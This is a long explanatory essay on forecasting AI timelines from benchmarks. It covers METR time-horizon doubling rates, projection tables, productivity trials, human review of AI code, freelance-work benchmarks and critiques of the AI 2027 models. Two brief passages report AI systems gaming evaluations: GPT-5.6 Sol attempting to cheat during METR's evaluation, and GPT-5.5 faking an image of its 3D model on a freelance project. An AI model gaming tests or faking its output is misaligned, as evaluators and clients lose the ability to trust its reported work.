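Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the similar rates are weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

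Fitting a single curve to all tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

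The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the curve assumed for success rates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute of a task's length, so that success rates fall exponentially as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon would then be log₂(1 / 0.8) times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that is just over 5 hours instead of 3.1.

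### Which years to include

In January 2026, with a new version called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time depends heavily on which years the forecaster includes:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
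| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(For models from before 2023, METR kept the old estimates. The old tasks now give 196 days instead of 207 because METR had added newer models since the original paper.)

Starting the trend in 2019 gives a longer record, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models. A reason to start in 2024 instead is that companies have changed how they train AI, so older models may no longer be a good guide. But Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven frontier models. Forecasters may also be tempted to look at the chart first and then choose the window with the steepest line.

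The choice of tasks also affects how steep the trend is. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter on the new suite than on the old one, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. Lowering the early points and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models haven't changed.

METR later found a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January doubling times are probably slightly too short. A 20% cut at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 92 days, because it would remove about 0.3 of the 8.2 doublings in that period.

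Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly close to four months, or 122 days. Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026 on his website, gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole record. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, though models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

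Two models are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. The Mythos preview reached at least 16 hours about 384 days later. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times, on average every 96 days or so at most.

So 122 days seems a reasonable central assumption, and 196.5 days now looks cautious. A forecaster who uses the slower rate has to believe that the faster pace since 2024 is temporary. Todd says this was a reasonable worry in early 2025, when he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends, but progress has stayed on the faster trend since.

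### Joining many benchmarks into one index

METR's suite consists mainly of software tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmarks from many subjects in its Epoch Capabilities Index. No model has been run on every benchmark, so Epoch can't average the scores. Many older models were never run on later benchmarks, and the early benchmarks are too easy for current models.

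Epoch's solution comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer chooses all of these values together to fit the known scores as closely as possible.

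Suppose that a is 1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark. A newer model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one, and the newest scores 50% on the hard one. The log-odds of 10%, 50% and 90% are -2.2, 0 and 2.2, so each model is 2.2 units above the one before it. The newest model is therefore 4.4 units above the old one, although the two have no benchmark in common. Epoch then converts the units to a more convenient scale.

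The index covers more skills, but its points don't mean anything outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. People can't picture 161 points the way they can picture a 16-hour task.

Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The AI Futures Project used 15 points a year in its projection, which starts from a score of 161.

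Suppose a forecaster uses a score of 200 points to stand for an event. Starting from 161, the wait is 2.8 years at 14 points a year, 2.6 years at 15 and 2.4 years at 16.4, so the choice of rate changes the forecast by only about 0.4 years. But if the right threshold is 230, the wait at 15 points a year grows by two years, and the index does not show which threshold is right.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on whether the forecaster can see unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes how METR investigated progress inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. From public models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and that the pace otherwise stayed the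 same. Most forecasters see only public models, so they may notice an acceleration late.

### From today's horizon to a date

Once the forecaster has a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time D, the projection is short:

days until the target = D × log₂(target / current horizon).

The following table starts with the Mythos preview in mid-March 2026, with its 50% horizon taken as exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon as 3.1 hours. The targets are a work-month of 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues also used, and a work-year of 2,000 hours.

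| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 122 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 3.4 | 301 days (January 2027) | 413 days (May 2027) | 665 days (January 2028) |
| Work-month, 80% success | 5.8 | 512 days (August 2027) | 702 days (February 2028) | 1,130 days (April 2029) |
| Work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | 620 days (November 2027) | 850 days (July 2028) | 1,369 days (December 2029) |
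| Work-year, 80% success | 9.3 | 831 days (June 2028) | 1,139 days (April 2029) | 1,834 days (March 2031) |

The earliest and latest dates are more than four years apart, though all of them start from the same model. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% takes 2.4 more doublings, which adds 211 days at the fastest rate and 465 at the slowest. Changing the target from a work-month to a work-year takes 3.6 more doublings, which adds between 319 and 704 days. Switching from the fastest rate to the slowest multiplies every wait by 2.2, which adds a year to the wait for the easiest target and 2.7 years to the wait for the hardest.

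Errors in the starting point matter less. If the Mythos preview's 50% horizon was really 32 hours, all the 50% dates would move earlier by one doubling time, which is between three and six and a half months.

The example assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time. The original study's doubling times of 204 and 207 days support this, but the two rates may not stay so close. If companies found it harder to make AI reliable than to get it to complete long tasks some of the time, the 80% horizon might double every 150 days while the 50% horizon doubled every 122. The 80% horizon would then reach one work-year in 1,400 days instead of 1,139.

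In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a 50% horizon of one work-month around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The column with the slowest trend gives January 2028, even though its doubling time is nearly the same as theirs. The date is earlier mostly because the projection starts from a higher point, as models released since their forecast have been well above their trend line.

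The November update allows another rough check. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, 172 days after the table's starting date. By then, the 50% horizon should have been 61 hours at the fastest rate, about 43 hours at the middle rate and 29 hours at the slowest. A work week is about 40 hours, closest to the middle projection. This supports the middle rate only weakly, because METR had changed its tasks and the 16-hour figure was a minimum.

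Forecasts for other kinds of work need a different starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests at 50 to 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. But horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or a lag of roughly two years if each doubling takes 122 days.

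### Will the doubling time stay constant?

Extending a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale means assuming that every doubling will take as long as the one before. Kwa and colleagues expect that training AI to act more independently and using it to automate AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on growth in computing power could slow it.

Some also argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential. An AGI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, and a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. So if such an AGI is possible, the doubling time must shorten at some point. The argument doesn't show when that will happen, or whether it has started.

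Suppose that the next doubling takes D days and each one after that takes r times as long as the last. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) days.

With D = 122, small changes in r have these effects:

| Each doubling takes | Work-month, 50% success | Work-year, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 366 days (March 2027) | 764 days (April 2028) |
| The same time | 413 days (May 2027) | 1,139 days (April 2029) |
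| 10% more time than the last | 464 days (June 2027) | 1,750 days (December 2030) |

The shape of the curve changes the date by about three months in total for the nearer target and by nearly three years for the more distant one. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 122 / 0.1 = 1,220 days, in July 2029.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are very sensitive to this choice. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which sets how quickly the doublings get easier or harder, can move the group's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that parameter.

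Past results can rule out some shapes for the trend. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line on an ordinary scale, or than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The current data are therefore a poor basis for estimating a ceiling, though one may still exist.

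Nguyen and Fithian argue that the time a task takes people may not be a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as equal tenfold increases.

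They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far. But nobody knows how much harder tasks get for AI as they lengthen beyond 30 hours. If month-long tasks are barely harder than week-long ones, a modest improvement in AI could raise the horizon from a week to a month. If they are much harder, the horizon could stall even while AI kept improving at the same pace.

### The shortage of long tasks

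The best models are also the hardest to measure. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the length of the others, and thinks these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time.

These errors make the best models' 50% horizons too long. A task whose length METR has overestimated is more likely to end up among the longest tasks, so that group probably contains more overestimates than underestimates. When METR tried to correct for this, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by roughly 25 to 40%, but METR is very uncertain about the size of the correction.

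Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can also change the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. METR suspects that the model is just good at this type of problem. Training on the public tasks could also have raised its scores, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of them.

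When METR added the Mythos preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. If a model passes nearly every task in the suite, METR can tell that its horizon is long but cannot measure it precisely. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had a further problem, because the horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. The longer tasks in the November suite should help METR measure longer horizons, but paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, so METR may have to rely even more on estimates.

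The choice of curve also matters most near the ceiling. According to METR's March note, reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In the worked example, at 122 days per doubling, the largest reduction would delay the 50% dates by 0.6 doublings, or about 76 days, and the largest increase would bring the 80% dates forward by one doubling, or 122 days.

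### Turning the dates into probabilities

The dates in the table still need probabilities. Resampling the tasks gives a range of dates, but that range reflects only measurement error. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

A simple way to include the first of these is to put a probability on each assumption. Suppose that a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress will stall before AI reaches an 80% horizon of one work-month. If it doesn't stall, the forecaster gives a 30% chance to doublings every 89 days, 50% to every 122 days and 20% to every 196.5 days. The chance of reaching the target is then

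- 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% by August 2027,
- 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 72% by February 2028, and
- 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 90% by April 2029.

A real forecast would spread the probability more smoothly across doubling times, since the true value could be 100 days or 150. The weights are still someone's opinion, as in an expert survey, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

All of these probabilities are about results on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research, so a forecast about jobs also needs an estimate of how well these results carry over to real work.

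## Inferring real capability from benchmark scores

A trend line can give a date for a 16-hour or 2,000-hour time horizon, but it can't show which of them, if either, would let a company do without its programmers. The best evidence of what a score means in practice comes from comparing AI systems' scores with how they perform in real work. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. That spring, experienced programmers took longer to finish jobs of about two hours when they could use it and similar tools. A forecaster who assumed that a model with a one-hour horizon would speed up everyday programming would have been wrong about these programmers.

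### How tests differ from work

Five differences between tests and work could make benchmark-based dates too early. Each might also turn out to matter less than it seems:

| Feature of tests | How it could delay the event | Why the delay could be short |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | At work, someone often has to find out what the customer wants | People can write better instructions, and AI can ask questions |
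| Automatic scoring | Companies can easily train AI on work that a program can mark, so other skills may lag | Automatic tests sometimes reject good work, and AI may learn to judge the rest |
| Little context | Employees rely on years of unwritten knowledge about a project | Companies can write more of it down, and AI reads quickly |
| Few mistakes with lasting costs | A failed test costs almost nothing, but a deleted database can ruin a business | People can check or undo much of the work before it does harm |
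| Low demands on reliability | A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs | AI can make several attempts and check its own work |

The time spent checking an AI's work matters as much as its success rate. Suppose an AI succeeds at half of a worker's one-hour tasks, and the worker redoes the rest. If checking each result takes 10 minutes, the AI saves an average of 20 minutes per task (0.5 × 60 − 10). If checking takes 40 minutes, the AI adds an average of 10 minutes per task, although its benchmark score is the same.

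### Programmers with and without AI

The spring 2025 trial was a randomised experiment by METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each of the 246 tasks whether the programmer could use AI.

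Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts overestimated the benefit even more, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. It was also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Several of these causes would be weaker in a small new project, where the same tools might have saved a lot of time.

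METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

METR considers these results unreliable, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put more people off. The true speedup is therefore probably larger than the measured one, but there is no way to tell from the data how much larger.

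A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimates a speedup of 6% overall and only 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These estimates still leave out the tasks that the programmers never submitted.

Surveys avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but they depend on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median participant said AI had made them three times as fast. Their estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Asked the same question about each year, they put the value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

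Errors in these impressions matter for forecasts, because Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles programmers' speed relies partly on staff surveys. In the 2025 trial, the programmers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI (1 / 0.8), when they had worked 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19). They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If staff made the same error, a reported uplift of 2x would really be about 1.34x. In Kokotajlo's simple projection of coding uplift, that would delay the Automated Coder by about eight months. People may have become better judges of AI's help since 2025, so this correction could be too large.

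### Automatic scores and human reviewers

Automatic scoring is one reason an AI can do well on tests and still slow people down. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests in 38% of attempts. But the researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged.

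Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix code that had passed, while the original programmers took about 78 minutes per task. An AI can therefore do most of a job and still score zero if the standard is work that needs no changes.

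A larger study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written contributions without telling them who had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them, so METR adjusted the AI's results for the reviewers' strictness. After adjustment, the AI's acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below its automatic score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the work that passed the automatic tests.

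A forecaster also needs to know whether the gap is growing. A constant gap only makes the forecast date later, but a growing one means the benchmark trend also overstates how fast real capability is improving. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, which suggests that the gap is growing. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the best model at each point in time.

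The study may underestimate AI, because each system had one attempt and, unlike a person, no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. METR found this flaw in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

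Applying human standards could shorten time horizons considerably. On the curve for the Mythos preview, the chance of passing a one-hour task is 91%. If reviewers accepted only half of the work that passed, they would accept about 45% at that length. The 50% horizon under human review would then be less than an hour instead of 16 hours, a lag of at least four doublings, or 16 months at 122 days per doubling. This example is pessimistic because the Mythos preview probably writes better code than the models in the study.

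### Whole freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* extends human review to other kinds of work. It describes 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which they say yes.

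When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. In mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that earlier result was based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation.

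Part of the increase came from a better harness, the software around a model during a test. The new harness added a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget also rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. These changes make the trend harder to extrapolate, but they also make the test more realistic, since companies would pay for the same improvements.

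The projected date depends heavily on the threshold chosen. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is 2.0 in log-odds over about eight months. If progress continued at that rate, the best system would reach 50% about seven months after the 15.8% score, in early 2027, and 90% about 16 months after it, in late 2027. This projection uses only two data points, and the harness changed between them.

Even a score of 90% would not show whether AI could do freelancers' whole jobs, because Scale Labs excluded projects that involved talking to clients, and every project comes with a written brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the RLI and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well-defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate entire professions.

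The RLI is also a problem for forecasts that use a time horizon as the threshold for remote work in general. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate didn't fall as projects got longer, so a time horizon fitted to these results would mean very little. For example, current models can't properly transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

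Human review is expensive, so the center tried using an AI judge, adjusted to match people's verdicts on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times what human reviewers gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of work AI still does badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but its scores would make AI seem closer to any fixed threshold than it is.

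### More code than finished software

Even work that people accept may not increase what a company produces. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each new user of AI tools with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of three generations of tools, ending with agents that work on their own:

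| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%. The number of new apps increased in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

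Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, final output is

Y = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × L⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and L is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Doubling A raises Y by 21%, and making A infinite raises it by only 26%. To get much more output, the company needs more human effort or AI that can take over the human part.

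The study is observational, so people may have adopted AI just as they were about to do more work anyway, although the researchers checked for this in several ways. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. This matters a great deal for the Automated Coder, because an AI company could benefit from code it never releases.

Some evidence points to larger gains inside such a company. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models estimated those times, and nobody knows how typical the Codex team is.

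None of these studies gives a threshold for AGI or an Automated Coder, so people who build timeline models have to choose one some other way.

### Comparing AI with the brain

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) based its forecast on computing power rather than test scores. Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI, using biology as a guide. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history may have done about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, which were based on training an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain.

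The forecast date is when a developer can afford the required computation. Cotra assumed roughly that spending on the largest training run would double every two years for a while, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed about as often. Together these give 1.3 doublings a year (1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5), so the gap shrinks by a factor of ten every 2.6 years. Getting from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ at that pace would take 43 years. Her full model would take longer, because spending can't keep doubling for that long.

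The range is so wide that the forecast date depends largely on which biological comparison is chosen. By most estimates, training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it didn't transform the economy, so using as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime was not enough.

Cotra's first median for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI could be transformative by automating AI research, which might require less computation. In a 2023 discussion, her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 13 years away. That is a different event, so comparing it with the 2040 forecast doesn't show how much her views had changed.

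### Adding time for missing abilities

The AI Futures Project used a method called "benchmarks and gaps" as one of two timeline models for *AI 2027*. The target was a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The method starts with the date when AI will match the best human results on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. It then adds time for each ability that the benchmark doesn't test:

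date = date of top RE-Bench score + gap₁ + gap₂ + … + gapₙ.

The gaps included working on longer projects, handling larger bodies of code, doing without quick feedback and becoming cheap enough. The forecasters also allowed for unforeseen problems. They estimated each gap as a range and ran many simulations, in which AI sped up research as it improved.

This method shows where the forecaster is uncertain. A reader who thinks the estimate for the unwritten-context gap is too short can change only that estimate. But adding the median lengths of the gaps doesn't give the median total. Suppose there are six independent gaps, each with a median of six months and a one-in-six chance of taking more than 16 months. The medians add up to 36 months, but the median of the total is about 52 months, because one or two of the gaps will usually take much longer than expected.

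The gaps are also hard to estimate from data because they concern abilities that the benchmark doesn't measure. The model wasn't the only basis for the scenario's dates. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says its overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

### Setting a horizon for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's next model, which came out around the end of 2025, combined computing power with METR's results. It works in four steps:

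1. Relate time horizons to "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would have.
3. Work out how much effective compute a model needs to reach that horizon.
4. Simulate how quickly companies will get there, allowing for AI that speeds up research.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon in the second step from three years of work to one. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

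A simple calculation helps to show which inputs matter most. It leaves out effective compute and extends the earlier projection from the Mythos preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours to longer requirements. The first doubling again takes 122 days:

| Each doubling takes | 1 work-year | 3 work-years | 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | June 2028 | August 2028 |
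| The same time | April 2029 | November 2029 | June 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | December 2030 | April 2032 | January 2034 |

Going from three work-years to one brings the date forward by about six months if each doubling takes the same time, and by only two months if doublings speed up. Kokotajlo's median moved by about 18 months, so most of the change probably had other causes. For example, the AI Futures Project switched to METR's newer set of tasks, on which horizons have grown faster since 2024.

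In this table, the pace of the doublings affects the arrival date more than the required horizon does. Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 is close to the top row. Lifland's forecast of mid-2030 matches a constant pace and a required horizon of ten years, though other combinations would give the same date.

The AI Futures Project's next update changed the dates only slightly, but the group was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved. A member of the group told a reader that the forecast may become less certain if the Automated Coder seems further away a year from now. Computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of remaining progress would take longer.

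### The dispute over the *AI 2027* model

The blogger titotal published the most detailed criticism of the earlier model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One of its main objections was to the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the last, which would mean that the starting point hardly matters.

The table's top row has the same weakness. If today's best AI had a horizon of one second instead of 3.1 hours, which is 11,000 times shorter, the date for one work-year would move only from April 2028 to March 2029. If each doubling took the same amount of time, the date would move from April 2029 to October 2033. The benchmark therefore adds little information to the forecast.

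titotal also argued that the model's assumptions about how much AI was already speeding up research didn't fit past progress, that the code differed from the written description in places, and that many other curves would fit the same few data points. The wider complaint was that readers might make important decisions because of a model that looked more rigorous than it was.

Lifland replied that some of the criticisms were right, and the group corrected parts of the model. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that an AGI's horizon would be infinite. He also said the forecasts had never depended on the model alone, and that an imperfect explicit model is more useful than intuition.

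Lifland is right that the explicit model was useful, since titotal couldn't have found these problems if the group hadn't published its code and assumptions. But his argument for acceleration doesn't show that 10% is the right amount. If the result depends heavily on the forecasters' judgement, it deserves about as much trust as that judgement.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions routinely test influential timeline models by changing the main assumptions and comparing predictions with outcomes. Simpler models would be easier to test. METR (2026) says in its February progress report that one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development.

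### When AI speeds up AI research

Evidence from real work suggests that benchmark trends overstate how useful AI is. But simply extending those trends could underestimate future progress. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them even more, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. METR's finding that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 fits this argument, though other causes could explain it.

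The size of the effect depends on what else slows research down. Suppose that coding takes up half of a research project, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take up the other half. If AI multiplies coding speed by s, the whole project goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / s)

times as fast. That is 1.33 times for an s of 2 and 1.90 times for an s of 20. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the speed of the project.

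The current trend already includes whatever help AI gives researchers now, so only further improvements should shorten the doubling time. If s rose from 2 to 20, research would go 1.43 times as fast as today, and a doubling time of 122 days would fall to about 85. Even 85 days is probably too short, because progress also depends on growth in computing power, which better coding doesn't directly increase.

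People who expect much faster progress reply that AI will also learn to choose good experiments and interpret the results, which would shrink the formula's fixed half. If AI made that half five times as fast, the project would go 8 times as fast with an s of 20 (1 / (0.1 + 0.025)). Experiments would still need computing time, so the speedup depends heavily on whether AI can learn as much from fewer or smaller ones.

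For this reason, Sarma and colleagues consider the speedup of AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but the 2025 trial is a reason to check their staff's impressions against how long projects actually take.

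## Deciding whether a forecast came true

When a forecast's deadline passes, someone has to compare its wording with what happened. Many public AI forecasts come from speeches and headlines, so the wording is often vague. Even a precise question about a benchmark score can become hard to judge if the benchmark's owner corrects the test or a company runs it with different software.

### A procedure for the deadline

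A judge can go through these steps:

1. Find the earliest published wording and save a dated copy, because later summaries often change or drop conditions.
2. Identify the version of the benchmark, the harness, the number of attempts and the spending limit. If the forecast leaves any of these open, find the result under each reasonable choice.
3. Decide what had to happen before the deadline. A system can exist months before anyone tests it, and a tester can wait months before publishing the result.
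4. Find out who did the measuring, whether they picked the result from several runs, and whether anyone independent has repeated it.
5. Check each condition separately. One failed condition is enough for a "no".
6. Answer "yes" or "no" if every reasonable reading leads to the same answer. If reasonable readings give opposite answers, or nobody can ever get the evidence, annul the question, so that it counts neither for nor against the forecaster. If the evidence is still on its way, wait.
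7. Publish the reasons, and say what new evidence would reverse the verdict.

Annulment is easy to abuse. If a forecaster has five hits and five misses, a friendly judge can raise the hit rate from 50% to 62.5% by annulling two of the misses. Hiding the forecaster's identity from the judge helps prevent this.

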